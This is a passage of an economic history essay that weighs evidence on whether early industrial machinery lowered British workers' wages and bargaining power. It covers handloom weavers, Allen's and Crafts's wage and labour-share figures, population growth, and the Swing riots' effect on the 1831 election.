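The Colne family had already lost more than half its earnings by 1820, when power looms could do less than a tenth of the country's cotton weaving. If handweavers worked longer hours than Allen assumes, as many did when rates fell, the power looms' share was even smaller.

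Even a tenth could matter, because a small drop in the price of cloth took away a large part of a weaver's pay, which was what remained of that price after the cost of yarn and the manufacturer's expenses. In Allen's model, a fall of only 11 per cent in the price of cloth would have reduced weavers from their boom earnings to a building labourer's wage. But handweavers added far more cloth to the market than the machines did. Their number grew by about 56,000 between 1806 and 1820, more than two and a half times the number of handweavers equivalent to all the power looms in the country.

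The rival explanation is mainly that weaving was too easy to enter. Duncan Bythell, whose 1969 study of the handloom weavers Acemoglu and Johnson use heavily, described a trade that people could learn easily, practise at home and enter with little money. The boom drew in thousands, including many former spinners. Cunningham relates that so many farm labourers left for the loom that farmers had to raise wages to find workers. In the 1808 debate, the MP Davies Giddy blamed the weavers' distress on wages that had once been too high and, he said, had attracted more people than the trade could support. With no limit on entry, newcomers kept arriving until weaving paid no better than the worst alternative.

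War made the weavers' situation worse by disrupting trade. Britain's Orders in Council, decrees that restricted neutral countries' trade with Napoleonic Europe, led the United States to cut its own trade with Britain. Cotton was vulnerable because it depended heavily on exports. The Manchester petitioners of 1811 asked for the Orders to be revoked and for a general peace, and said their grievances "would then cease". Neither their petition nor the Bolton petition mentions machines. Cunningham rejected machinery as the cause of the distress in these years, because the power loom was "still in its infancy".

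The petitions are not conclusive, because employers were suffering too and a complaint about the war could unite them with their workers. Somebody must also have proposed restrictions on labour-saving machines, since the committee of 1811 rejected them. But the contrast with later petitions is significant, because by 1830, according to Hansard, petitioning weavers did name machinery as one of the chief causes of their distress.

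After 1820, the power loom made the damage from slumps last longer for handloom weavers. One weaving family in Colne saw its earnings fall to 24 shillings a week in 1817 and recover to nearly 29 the following year. In the depression of 1825 to 1827, its earnings fell from 19 shillings to under 12, and they did not rise above 15 again in any year up to 1833. Weavers in east Lancashire rose in April 1826 and smashed power looms across the district. The Open University's *'Alas Poor Weavers'* concludes that the depression tore apart a way of life that never fully recovered. The slump explains the sudden drop, but the lasting loss needs another cause. E. H. Hunt, a historian fairly optimistic about wages in this period, also held that effective mechanisation after 1820 "most decisively forced down wages".

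The power loom kept handloom weavers poor after 1820, when trade might otherwise have revived their pay, but it can account for only a minor part of the fall in their pay before then. The Luddite attacks and Peterloo both happened before 1820, which weakens the case for automation as their main cause.

### Did high pay bring the machine?

Allen reverses cause and effect, arguing that the weavers' high pay made the power loom worth developing. Horrocks's loom of 1803 made only 35 passes of the shuttle a minute, about half the speed of a good handweaver. It could compete because factories ran it for longer hours, hired women at lower pay to work it, and used a new yarn-dressing machine that let one weaver tend two looms.

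Allen calculated the return on a mill of 100 power looms at the prices of 1800 to 1814. With the dressing machine, a loom had to make about 38 passes of the shuttle a minute to earn 15 per cent, close to the speed Horrocks achieved. Allen then repeated the calculation as if handweavers had earned only a building labourer's wage. The required speed rose to about 64 passes, which inventors reached only after many more years of improving looms already in use. He concludes that without the boom in weavers' pay, perhaps nobody would have financed the power loom's development.

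Ireland offers some support for the link between wages and mechanisation. Power looms needed only small changes to weave linen, but in the 1840s manufacturers in Ulster still used handweavers because their wages were low. The manufacturers began to install power looms after the Famine reduced the population and wages rose. Cunningham similarly observed that low rates for handweaving delayed the power loom in England. Weavers' pay there was high enough around 1800 to encourage invention, but it then fell enough to slow adoption until the machines improved.

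If Allen is right, high wages explain much of what the third step of the argument attributes to political power. On his account, manufacturers wanted to replace weavers because weavers were expensive, and would have wanted to whoever had the vote. The explanation works less well for spinning. Allen argues that rising pay also prompted the spinning machines of the 1760s and 1770s, but Humphries and Schneider (2018), in *Spinning the industrial revolution*, collected evidence on spinners' productivity and wages and found no high-wage economy in spinning.

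### Independence and the factory

By 1820 factory work paid better than handloom weaving, but 240,000 people stayed at their looms. E. P. Thompson, in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), attributed this partly to the way of life weavers would have had to give up. At home, children wound bobbins and older ones helped at the loom, the family ate together at times it chose, and people could talk or sing as they worked. In a factory the employer set the hours and watched the workers, and a weaver became a servant or a "hand". Acemoglu and Johnson add that factory owners in the same area made it difficult to leave by agreeing not to hire workers who had quit each other's mills.

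Thompson's point matters for the argument because bargaining power depends partly on control over one's own work, and wage data do not measure the loss of that control. But attachment to independence cannot fully explain why weavers stayed in handweaving. Factories employed only 11,000 weavers in 1820, often women and children, whom owners could pay less and control more easily. Spinning was already mechanised, and no other industry in Lancashire was growing fast enough to take in the rest. Bythell found that weavers left the trade slowly until factory work of all kinds expanded from the 1820s.

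The later figures suggest that weavers had stayed at their handlooms more for lack of other jobs than out of pride. Between 1831 and 1839, cotton factories added about 72,000 workers, and the number of handloom weavers fell from 240,000 to 135,000. Some of that decline must have come from old weavers dying and their children choosing other work, so the figures don't show that the same people moved from handlooms to factories.

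Thompson also doubted that machinery could explain the politics of these years. He thought observers from conservative magistrates to Friedrich Engels had drawn too direct a connection in believing that steam power and the cotton mill had created a new working class and its rebellions. The Industrial Revolution, he wrote, "commenced as a description" and had become an explanation. He traced the radical movement back to the political societies of the 1790s and gave artisans and weavers a larger part in it than factory workers. The Luddites and many of the marchers at Peterloo came from the older hand trades. This fits poorly with John Thelwall's idea that large workshops would teach people to make demands, because people who worked in cottages and small shops were already making them.

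### Ricardo changes his mind

David Ricardo had long believed that machinery benefited everyone. He thought that demand for labour would stay the same, wages would be no lower, and workers would gain from cheaper goods. He told the Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter, "On Machinery", to the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. He wrote there that replacing human labour with machinery was "often very injurious to the interests of the class of labourers".

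Ricardo explained that he had wrongly assumed that whenever a society's net income rose, its gross income rose too. Net income is the rent and profit that landlords and capitalists receive, while gross income is everything produced, including what supports the workers. He imagined a capitalist who spends £13,000 a year on wages. The workers produce £15,000 worth of food and other necessities, and the capitalist consumes the £2,000 difference, which is his profit.

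One year he sets half of them to building a machine. At the end of the year he has a machine worth £7,500 and only £7,500 worth of necessaries. He takes his usual £2,000, which leaves £5,500 to pay wages the next year. His capital and his profit are as large as before, but he can employ fewer than half as many people at the old wage.

Senior, in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), restated this mechanism and disputed how often it would occur. Ricardo expected capital to go abroad if Britain discouraged machinery, so he did not want to discourage it. Joel Mokyr and colleagues read him as believing that higher productivity would eventually lead to more saving and more demand for labour.

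Acemoglu and Johnson suggest that the weavers changed Ricardo's mind. He had dismissed a similar argument from the economist John Barton in 1817. He then entered Parliament in 1819 and served on a Poor Law committee that heard much about low wages. Their suggestion is plausible, but they acknowledge that nobody has found the moment when he changed his view. His example also concerns food and a machine, with no mention of looms. If the weavers did persuade him, he drew a sound theoretical conclusion from a case in which machines had done only a small part of the damage by 1821.

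### The hand spinners

Spinning machines destroyed far more work than the power loom did. Schneider estimates in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* that about 700,000 people, or 8 per cent of the British population, spun wool, flax or cotton by hand around 1770. Nearly all were women, with some children. They fitted spinning around other tasks and relied on it in seasons when farms had no work for them. By 1851 less than 1 per cent of the population worked in the factory jobs the new technology had created, and more than half of those workers were men and boys.

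Britain kept no unemployment statistics, so Schneider used more than 200 descriptive sources. Around 1770 the writer Arthur Young toured England and found work for women widely available. In 1834 a royal commission on the Poor Laws surveyed parishes, and 1,563 replied. Of these, 34 per cent had little or irregular work for women, and 14 per cent had none. Schneider also matched places that appear in both surveys. More than 40 per cent of them had spinning around 1770. None reported it in 1834, when half had little or irregular work for women.

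Other causes, such as the farming depression after 1815, are possible over a gap of more than sixty years. But several parishes blamed the loss of spinning without being asked about it. Cunningham had already judged the failure of spinning "a more widely diffused and serious evil" than the weavers' distress.

These findings correct the more optimistic account of spinning that Acemoglu and Johnson take from the historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond, in which expanding trade soon absorbed displaced workers. That may describe Lancashire, where a former spinner could take up a loom, but women who had spun wool in Suffolk villages had no weaving boom nearby.

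Crowds destroyed some spinning machines in the 1770s, and a pamphlet in 1780 proposed taxing the machines. But the Hammonds found no further attempts to stop them in the cotton trade after riots in 1779. Like the weavers, the hand spinners had no vote. Their loss was larger than the weavers' early losses and more clearly caused by machines, but losing work to a machine was not enough to make them a political force, and they produced no movement comparable to the Luddites. They worked part-time in scattered cottages and had no trade clubs, while weavers lived close together and could organise around a common piece rate.

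## Did the Industrial Revolution hold down wages across Britain?

The claim that automation weakened workers in general depends on evidence that wages lagged behind output across Britain. The ruin of one trade is not enough, because people who believe in the productivity bandwagon accept that machines put some workers out of a job, and expect higher wages elsewhere to make up for it. Even the 240,000 cotton handloom weavers of 1820 were at most about one in twenty of Britain's workers.

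The usual evidence that the Industrial Revolution held down wages is "Engels' pause", a period in which output per worker rose but real wages barely did. Allen named it after Friedrich Engels, who wrote in 1845 that industrialists "grow rich on the misery of the mass of wage earners". In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) reported that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent. Frey uses the 1780–1840 figures in *The Technology Trap* to argue that the gains from early machinery went overwhelmingly to industrialists.

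Allen attributed the pause to a shortage of capital, not to weak unions or a narrow franchise. In his model, the new techniques required machines and factories, and the growing towns required houses and streets. Labour was a poor substitute for any of these, so making workers more productive added little to output until investment caught up. Because capital was scarce, its yearly return rose from about 10 per cent in the late eighteenth century to more than 20 per cent by the middle of the nineteenth. Workers on average saved nothing, while capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits and landlords about a seventh of their rents. Higher profits therefore paid for most of the extra investment, which rose from about 6 per cent of national income in 1760 to 11 per cent in the 1830s. Around 1850 there was enough capital, and wages began to grow in line with output.

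Allen's model poses a problem for Acemoglu and Johnson, who credit votes and unions with much of the rise in wages after 1850. The model includes neither, yet it reproduces both the pause in wage growth and its end. Allen fitted it to the division of income in 1770 and 1860 but not to the years between, so the match in timing is evidence for it. But a model without politics can still fit events in which politics mattered, and Allen did not test the two explanations against each other.

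### Two measures of the real wage

The economic historian Nicholas Crafts disputed the pause itself. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2020) first corrects the growth figures for output per worker and real wages between 1780 and 1840. By Allen's own method, the rise in output per worker comes to 39 per cent, not 46. The 12 per cent rise in real wages comes from an index by Charles Feinstein, and Allen's revised version of that index gives 18 per cent. With these corrections, output per worker grew about twice as fast as real wages, instead of nearly four times as fast.

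Crafts then used new estimates of national output that Stephen Broadberry and colleagues had published in 2015. From 1770 to 1820, output per worker rose by only about 16 per cent and the real consumption wage by about 12 per cent. Living standards barely improved, but output per worker also grew little, so there were few gains for anyone to take from workers.

He objects mainly to the choice of wage measure. The real consumption wage measures living standards, but the labour share depends on the real product wage, which adjusts pay for the price of what the economy produces.

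Suppose a worker makes 10 yards of cloth a day, the cloth sells for a shilling a yard, and the worker earns 5 shillings. A machine doubles output to 20 yards, and competition halves the price to sixpence. The cloth still brings in 10 shillings and the worker still earns 5, so labour's share remains a half. The wage now buys 10 yards instead of 5, so the real product wage has doubled along with output. But if the worker spends everything on bread, and the price of bread hasn't changed, living standards haven't changed either. An economist who compared output with the consumption wage would wrongly conclude that the employer had kept the whole gain.

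Britain exported cotton cloth, which was rapidly getting cheaper, while its workers spent much of their pay on food. Between 1801 and 1840, the quantity of imports Britain could buy with a given quantity of exports fell by 44 per cent. Foreign customers thus received part of the benefit of the new machines through lower prices.

Crafts's figures show how far the two measures diverge. The first three columns of numbers are indices that start at 100 in 1770.

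| Year | Output per worker | Real consumption wage | Real product wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 61.0% |
| 1780 | 104.0 | 105.2 | 97.0 | 56.8% |
| 1800 | 113.8 | 109.3 | 104.2 | 55.8% |
| 1820 | 115.9 | 111.6 | 112.2 | 59.0% |
| 1830 | 124.7 | 114.3 | 124.3 | 60.7% |
| 1840 | 143.9 | 127.1 | 139.8 | 59.2% |
| 1850 | 154.3 | 148.9 | 165.3 | 65.3% |

Because the real product wage equals the labour share times output per worker, the share in one year is enough to calculate the share in any other:

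labour share = share in the starting year × (growth of real product wage ÷ growth of output per worker)

Between 1770 and 1850, by Crafts's figures, the real product wage rose by 65.3 per cent and output per worker by 54.3 per cent. (His text dates both rises from 1780, but his index numbers show that they run from 1770.) The labour share therefore rose by about 7 per cent (1.653 ÷ 1.543 = 1.071), from 61.0 to 65.3 per cent of national income. In the same table, the real product wage rose by 44 per cent and output per worker by 38 per cent between 1780 and 1840, the years that Frey uses.

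Calculating the labour share with the consumption wage, which is the wrong measure, gives a very different result. The share then appears to fall from 61 per cent in 1770 to 54 per cent in 1840. Allen had to use consumption wages because nobody had yet produced a suitable price index for national output.

Labour's share was higher in 1850 than in any other year in the series, so using that year makes workers' position look unusually good. Crafts gives 60.2 per cent for 1860, although his index numbers imply about 62. It is safer to conclude that labour's share in the mid-nineteenth century was close to its 1770 level.

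His series does contain a pause, but it comes in the late eighteenth century, when labour's share fell by about five percentage points. Machinery is an unlikely cause, because four of those five points were lost in the 1770s, before Crompton had built his spinning mule, and cotton still made up only about 1 per cent of national output in the early 1780s.

Allen had foreseen part of this objection. He also calculated the labour share from money values, which avoids having to choose a price index, and found that it fell from 50 per cent in 1801 to 45 per cent in 1841. The fall is smaller than in his main series, and the calculation relies on older estimates of national income. In later work Allen used social tables, which are contemporaries' estimates of how many families belonged to each class and what they earned. From these he found that labour's share was 56.6 per cent in both 1798 and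 1846. The economic historian Gregory Clark estimates that it rose from 57.7 per cent in 1800 to 64.5 per cent in 1840. Allen's 2009 series, which falls to 44.4 per cent by 1860, is the outlier.

Crafts concluded that economists who want a historical case of labour-saving technology seriously reducing labour's share of national income "must look elsewhere". The evidence on national income favours his side of the dispute. But labour's share could have stayed stable even if machines displaced many people, because new work could have offset the losses. Crafts accepts that mechanisation was devastating for some workers.

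### Who gained, and how much there was to gain

Profits did grow much faster than wages. According to Crafts, profits rose from 17.2 per cent of national income in 1770 to 31.3 per cent in 1860. Land rents fell from 21.8 to 8.5 per cent over the same period, which accounts for nearly all of the rise in profits' share. He describes this as redistribution from the old rich to the new rich. He had to calculate profits as what remained after wages and rents, so any error in the wage figures also affects the profit figures, but not the decline in rents.

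Factory owners became richer relative to landowners, who dominated Parliament, while workers' share of income hardly moved. If political power follows income, these changes should have led more clearly to a contest between the two groups of property owners than to a loss of power by workers.

Slow growth in productivity also makes the pause less of a puzzle. In 1962 the economic historians Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that output per worker grew by 1.3 per cent a year between 1800 and 1830. Crafts's figure is 0.31 per cent. If the older estimate were right, a great deal of extra income would have gone to people other than wage earners. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) also found modest growth. In estimates revised in 2024 that allow for changes in population, productivity grew by 2 per cent a decade between 1600 and 1800 and by 5 per cent a decade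 between 1810 and 1860.

Famous inventions had little effect on the national figures because few people worked with them. In 1851 textiles, metals and machine-making together employed only 13.4 per cent of the workforce. Steam power added about 0.02 percentage points to annual growth in output per worker between 1800 and 1830. Its contribution peaked at about 0.4 points a year between 1850 and 1870, almost a century after James Watt patented his engine.

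Slow productivity growth alone would not rule out that machines held down wages, because so-so automation, which raises productivity only slightly, is the kind most likely to lower them. But this kind of automation should also lower the labour share, which did not fall after 1800.

Crafts thinks new tasks helped sustain the demand for labour. He points to the lower middle class, which grew from 253,000 families in 1798 to 649,000 in 1846, or from 8.6 to 15.4 per cent of all families. Acemoglu and Johnson date the spread of new tasks later, to the railway age that began in the 1830s and especially to the years after 1850. The family counts cannot settle this disagreement, because the additional shopkeepers and clerks may have been doing old kinds of work.

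### The growth of population

Even if labour's share held steady, living standards rose very slowly for a country with so many new inventions. The main rival to the machinery explanation is population growth, which left Britain with far more people to employ and feed. England's population had grown slowly for most of the eighteenth century, but by the end of the Napoleonic Wars it was growing by 1.5 per cent a year. People married younger, and vaccination and quarantine reduced deaths from smallpox and other epidemic diseases.

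Crafts and Mills (2020), in *The Race Between Population and Technology*, estimated how quickly the population could grow without reducing wages. In their model, better technology, or anything else that increases employers' demand for labour, raises wages, while a larger population lowers them. For 1570 to 1760, they estimated that growing demand for labour would have raised wages by 1.28 per cent a year if the population had stayed constant, and that each 1 per cent increase in population lowered wages by about 3.2 per cent. Wages would therefore fall if the population grew by more than 0.4 per cent a year (1.28 divided by 3.2). For 1761 to 1850, the corresponding estimates are 1.65 and 1.1, which raise this limit to 1.5 per cent.

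They then ran the model without the changes in births and deaths that began after 1760. In this simulation, real wages grew by 1.15 per cent a year between 1780 and 1840, compared with 0.15 per cent in reality. By 1840, simulated wages were 93 per cent higher than actual wages. Earlier marriage and higher birth rates accounted for more of the difference than lower death rates did.

In a second experiment, Crafts and Mills kept the population surge but assumed that the economy could grow no faster than it had before. Simulated wages fell to 12 per cent of their 1780 level by 1840. They do not regard this as realistic, since famine or emigration would have intervened long before then. But the result supports their view that industrialisation benefited workers immediately by preventing a large fall in living standards.

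Population plays a similar role in Allen's model. When Allen removed population growth from his simulation, the pause disappeared, because the country no longer had to use so much of its scarce capital to house and equip more workers. But the population grew just as fast after 1860, and wages still rose, so he thinks population growth could have caused the pause only in combination with technical change and a shortage of capital.

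The exact numbers are less certain than the general idea. After 1760, the estimated effect of population on wages has a standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, about twice the size of the estimate. Most of the rise in the speed limit comes from the fall in this effect from 3.2 to 1.1, and only a little from faster growth in the demand for labour. In an earlier paper, Crafts and Mills had put the effect at 0.7, even for the centuries before industrialisation.

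Industrialisation may also have caused some of the population growth. The sociologist Jack Goldstone argued that wage work allowed people to marry earlier. Other historians attribute the change to child allowances under the Poor Law or to new social customs, and Crafts and Mills consider the question open. If factories did cause the baby boom, the Industrial Revolution would be responsible for some of the damage that the model attributes to population.

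A regional comparison supports the population explanation without relying on the model. Between 1770 and 1840, the population of Lancashire, the centre of the cotton industry, rose by about 370 per cent, and farm labourers' real wages rose by 23 per cent. In rural Dorset, the population grew by only 80 per cent, yet farm labourers' real wages fell by a quarter. Wages did better where the machines were because growing industry could employ the extra people. Machines could still have harmed workers far from the factories. Lancashire's mills helped to destroy hand spinning in southern villages, and most of that loss would not show up in farm labourers' wages.

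The objection applies to Frey's method as well as his numbers. City Journal's review of his book complains that he reasons backwards, treating falling wages as evidence that a technology replaces workers and rising wages as evidence that it helps them. If population growth held wages down between 1780 and 1840, slow wage growth is weak evidence of whether the machines Britain was adopting replaced workers or helped them.

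Food prices are another possible explanation. Bad harvests and the wars with France made food expensive, and the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports, kept it expensive until 1846. Allen considers these causes incidental, since his model produces the pause without them. But they would explain why wages kept up less well with the price of bread than with the price of cloth. The Corn Laws were also a political cause, since a Parliament dominated by landowners could reduce workers' living standards with a tariff, regardless of the machines their employers used.

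### Higher estimates of wages

Some historians think workers' incomes grew much faster than Feinstein's index suggests. Clark estimates that real consumption wages rose by 46.5 per cent between 1780 and 1840, more than output per worker did. His estimate differs from Feinstein's mainly because he uses a different index of consumer prices. Allen argues that Clark improved some parts of the price index and made others worse, and that an index combining the best of both is much closer to Feinstein's. Even with Clark's prices, Allen finds a pause in wage growth, though a milder one.

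Most long wage series start from a day's pay and assume a number of working days, because nobody knows the actual number. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf, in *Unreal wages?* (2019), instead used payments to workers hired by the year, and concluded that the older method underestimates incomes during the Industrial Revolution. They estimated that incomes rose by 35 per cent between 1780 and 1840.

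Humphries and Weisdorf attribute the long growth of incomes to an "industrious revolution", in which people worked more days a year. A family that earns more by giup its free days is not paid more for each day's work, so higher annual incomes are compatible with weak bargaining power. They are harder to reconcile with a collapse in labour's share of national income, which Humphries and Weisdorf's own calculation puts at about 70 per cent in the mid-nineteenth century. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either of the higher wage series, but using them would strengthen his case.

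Acemoglu and Johnson reply that wages across the economy stayed largely flat until the 1820s or 1830s on the series they consider best. They prefer Allen's price index, and they stress that the rival series largely agree about timing, since even Clark's shows little increase until well into the 1810s. They cite a 2023 estimate by Morgan Kelly and colleagues, based on farm wages and adjusted for population changes in each county. In that estimate, real wages rose by only 8 per cent between 1770 and 1833 with Allen's prices, or 13 per cent with Clark's. Over the same years, Feinstein's wage series rises by 21 per cent and Clark's by 40 per cent.

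Pay was disappointing even in fast-growing industries. By one series, a coal miner earned the same money wage in 1822 as in 1800. In cotton factories, real wages fell by about 10 per cent between 1806 and 1820 and then rose little until about 1850. Acemoglu and Johnson conclude that employers shared hardly any of the gains from their machines.

These figures are good evidence that ordinary people waited a long time for better living standards, but weaker evidence about who received the gains, because they all measure what wages could buy in the shops. They therefore do not refute Crafts's calculation, which uses the price of what the economy produced. Low pay in a successful industry also does not by itself show that workers lacked power, because in a competitive labour market a profitable mill can hire people at the wage that surrounding farms and workshops pay.

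### The long run and a working life

The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey thinks the dispute concerns a small loss beside an enormous gain. In a review of *Power and Progress* on the Cato Institute's website, she argues that the world has become about 3,000 per cent better off over the past two centuries, after inflation. She writes that even workers whom the early machines left no better off gained "enormously in the long run". In her view, competition spread the gains without direction by the state. High profits attract rivals, who cut prices, and the lower prices raise the real incomes of the poor. She adds that farms and workshops had long hours too, and that people who moved to the crowded cities had reasons for going.

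The long-run gain far exceeds any plausible estimate of the early losses, but the people who lost were mostly not the people who gained. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015) remark in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* that wages took more than an average working lifetime to catch up with productivity. On the figures Crafts uses, the average real consumption wage rose by less than 5 per cent between 1800 and 1830. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth also quote the economic historian Hans-Joachim Voth, who judged that workers had received the modest gains of the years to 1850 in exchange for longer hours, harder work and worse health.

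Mokyr and colleagues find no evidence that machinery caused mass unemployment, and they describe the cottage trades as disappearing largely within one generation. A displaced weaver's children could become engineers or telegraph operators, and emigration to North America became increasingly possible after 1840, but neither helped a weaver who was already forty in 1820.

McCloskey's comparison is strongest against the view that Britain should have kept the machines out. If Crafts and Mills are even roughly right about population, workers would have been poorer without industrialisation within a generation, as well as in the long run. The comparison is much weaker against Acemoglu and Johnson, who agree that industrialisation eventually made workers far richer but dispute her explanation of how the gains reached them. A 3,000 per cent rise over two centuries is compatible with her emphasis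 on competition, Allen's on capital, and Acemoglu and Johnson's on unions and the vote.

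## Threshing machines, the Swing riots and the Reform Act of 1832

Threshing machines allow a test of whether machines changed British politics that national wage figures cannot provide, because farmers in some parishes bought them and farmers in others did not. The riots against them in 1830 also came shortly before Parliament widened the franchise, the set of people with the right to vote.

Threshing loosens grain from its husk. Labourers did it by hand in barns, beating the crop with a flail, two sticks joined by a strap. It gave them work in winter, when farms had little else for them to do. The economists Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth report in *Rage against the Machines* (2020) that threshing supplied up to half of a rural labourer's winter income. They cite a Canterbury landowner who said that in his parish, which had no machines, at least fifteen men could find threshing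 work until May.

Andrew Meikle invented the first threshing machine in 1786. Early models were expensive and unreliable, and most farmers who bought one did so after 1810. Horse-driven machines raised each worker's output about fivefold, and water-driven ones about tenfold. Women and boys could operate them. The machines produced the same grain with less labour and created no new skilled jobs, so they were close to pure automation.

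In 1834 unemployment rose from summer to winter by about 7.6 percentage points in parishes with threshing machines and 5.5 points in parishes without them. (Caprettini and Voth describe these figures as winter unemployment, but their table puts average winter unemployment at 12.8 per cent, so the figures are probably the seasonal rise.) Machines made no difference to unemployment in summer, when nobody threshed.

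The riots began in Kent in August 1830, spread across southern England and East Anglia, and peaked in November. Labourers burned barns and haystacks, demanded money and food from farmers and clergymen, and attacked 514 threshing machines before the end of the year. Many of the threatening letters that farmers received were signed "Captain Swing", a mythical figure like the Luddites' Ned Ludd. The riots comprised about 3,000 incidents in 45 counties. Troops put down the rising, and judges passed 252 death sentences, though most of the convicted went to prison or to penal colonies instead.

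### Machines and riots, parish by parish

Because nobody kept a register of threshing machines, Caprettini and Voth searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers, published between 1800 and July 1830, for the words "threshing machine". They found 549 advertisements, which either offered farms that had a machine for sale or lease or listed a manufacturer's customers. They added machines mentioned in official surveys of agriculture. They then compared 9,674 parishes, using a list of riots that a historical society had compiled from court records and newspapers. Riots broke out in 13.6 per cent of parishes without a recorded machine and 26.1 per cent of parishes with one.

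That gap could understate the effect of the machines if farmers who feared trouble avoided them, or overstate it if parishes with machines also had some other grievance. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil as an instrumental variable. Wheat was the only grain that early machines could thresh profitably, and British farmers found it hard to grow on heavy clay. Farmers on clay thus had less reason to buy a machine, but the soil itself should not have made labourers less likely to riot.

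After adjusting for population and other differences, Caprettini and Voth found that a parish entirely on heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines than a parish with none, and 0.218 fewer riots. If soil affected riots only through machines, the effect of one machine is the second number divided by the first:

0.218 ÷ 0.034 = 6.4 riots per machine

The estimate of 6.4 riots per machine cannot be literally true. The data contain about 600 machines, which at that rate would account for over 3,800 riots, but the data contain fewer than 3,000. Most machines probably never appeared in print. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but there were advertisements for one in only 36 of those parishes. If the advertisements and surveys missed nearly nine machines in ten everywhere, each actual machine would have led to about 0.7 riots.

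The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Before 1830, parishes on light soil had no more unrest than parishes on clay. The two groups also had similar population densities, shares of farm workers and spending on poor relief. Wheat farming might still have caused discontent independently of the machines, for instance if wheat farms hired many people for the harvest and few in winter. The lack of extra unrest before 1830 is evidence against this, though newspaper records of earlier riots are thin.

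Threshing machines seem to have caused less unrest where labourers could find other work. In the half of parishes closer to a manufacturing town, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the more distant half. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, on which labourers had often kept a cow or some sheep. These comparisons do not use the soil instrument, and Caprettini and Voth call them suggestive.

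The 2017 working-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in areas where the riots took place. This would be evidence for step three, though with fear of riots rather than votes influencing technology. The published article's summary omits the finding, so the finding is weaker support than the rest.

Machines were one cause among several. The harvests of 1828 and 1829 were poor, and the spring and summer of 1830 were unusually wet. Poor relief was under strain, and Irish immigrants competed for work. In 1834 a royal commission investigated 410 cases of rioting and attributed 300 to low wages and unemployment and the rest to agitators or beer shops. The 300 could include many riots over work lost to machines.

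Riots also spread by example. In *The Social Dynamics of Collective Action*, Leon-Ablan, Aidt and Satchell (2021) found that news of riots travelled through personal and trade networks rather than newspapers, and that local organisers helped the riots spread. In a working paper from the same project, Aidt and his co-authors estimated that this contagion multiplied the effect of local social and economic conditions by 2.65, so that conditions that would have led to 100 riots without it led to 265.

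### Why a threatened elite might share power

It is not obvious why a Parliament of landowners, with an army to call on, would respond to a revolt by widening the franchise. The best-known explanation comes from Acemoglu and James Robinson, a fellow Nobel laureate. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that elites did it to prevent revolution. Their model works as follows:

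1. A rich elite makes the laws, but the poor majority has some power without votes, because it can riot or rebel.
2. This power comes and goes. Revolt is more attractive in a recession, for example, when people have less to lose.
3. During a threat, the elite can hand over money and promise more. Once the threat has passed, nothing forces it to keep the promise, and the poor know this.
4. If the payments they can count on are worth less than a revolution, the poor will revolt. The elite can prevent this by giving them the vote, so that they can secure redistribution for themselves in quiet years too.

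Suppose that labourers can threaten revolution this year and have a one in five chance of being able to do so again in each of the next nine years. The elite offers each labourer £10 a year. A revolution would be worth £50 to each labourer over the ten years, after allowing for the destruction. With the vote, each labourer could get £6 a year by taxing the rich.

| Offer | What a labourer expects over ten years | Better than a revolution worth £50? |
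|---|---|---|
| £10 a year, if labourers believed the promise | £100 | Yes |
| £10 a year, paid only under threat, which returns one year in five | £10 + (9 × £2) = £28 | No |
| £10 a year, paid only under threat, which returns four years in five | £10 + (9 × £8) = £82 | Yes |
| The vote | £60 | Yes |

Labourers expect to receive £10 now but an average of only £2 a year after that, because the elite will pay only when it has to. A generous promise is therefore worth £28 to them, and they would rather revolt. With the vote, they would receive less per year than they were promised, but they could rely on it.

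In the third row, labourers who are dangerous in most years do not need the vote, because the elite has to keep paying them. The model predicts reform when the threat of revolt is serious but rare. The elite would instead suppress the revolt if that cost less than the £60 per labourer that the vote would cost.

### The election of 1831

In 1830 at most 3 per cent of the English population could vote. Many boroughs that had elected members of Parliament (MPs) since the Middle Ages had few inhabitants left. Dunwich in Suffolk, most of which had fallen into the sea, had 232 inhabitants and two MPs, while most large industrial towns had no MPs. The Tories defended this system. The Whigs, a rival aristocratic party led by Earl Grey, wanted to give seats to the industrial towns and votes to more property owners. A few Radicals wanted votes for all men.

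Grey became prime minister in November 1830, at the height of the riots. On 22 March 1831 his reform bill passed its second reading in the House of Commons by 302 votes to 301. Grey knew a majority of one would not be enough, so he asked the king for an election, which became in effect a referendum on the bill.

Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, studied that election in all 244 English constituencies. They counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each constituency, which averaged 9.5, and measured the share of its seats that Whigs and Radicals won. They also took account of each constituency's 1826 vote, economy, electorate and local patrons' influence.

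Each additional riot nearby was associated with a rise of 0.47 percentage points in the reformers' share of seats. The riots did not predict the result of the 1830 election, which was held before they peaked. Riots between 50 and 75 kilometres away made no significant difference in 1831. Both findings suggest that voters were reacting to violence near their homes, and that the riots had not simply happened in places that already favoured the Whigs.

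Aidt and Franck also matched constituencies that had more than one riot nearby with similar constituencies that had one or none. Separately, they used travel time from Sevenoaks in Kent, where they place the first riots, as an instrumental variable. Riots spread outwards from Kent, so distant constituencies had fewer of them whatever their politics. The instrumental-variable estimate was much larger, at 2.53 points per riot.

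The choice of method matters because Aidt and Franck conclude that the reformers would not have won their majority without the riots. In July 1831 the new House of Commons passed the bill's second reading by a majority of 136. England had 489 seats, and each seat that changed hands would have moved the majority by two votes. These figures allow a rough estimate of the result without the riots.

| Method | Average gain for reformers from the riots | English seats | Majority without the riots |
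|---|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison | 4.5 points | about 22 | about 92 |
| Matching | 11 points | about 54 | about 28 |
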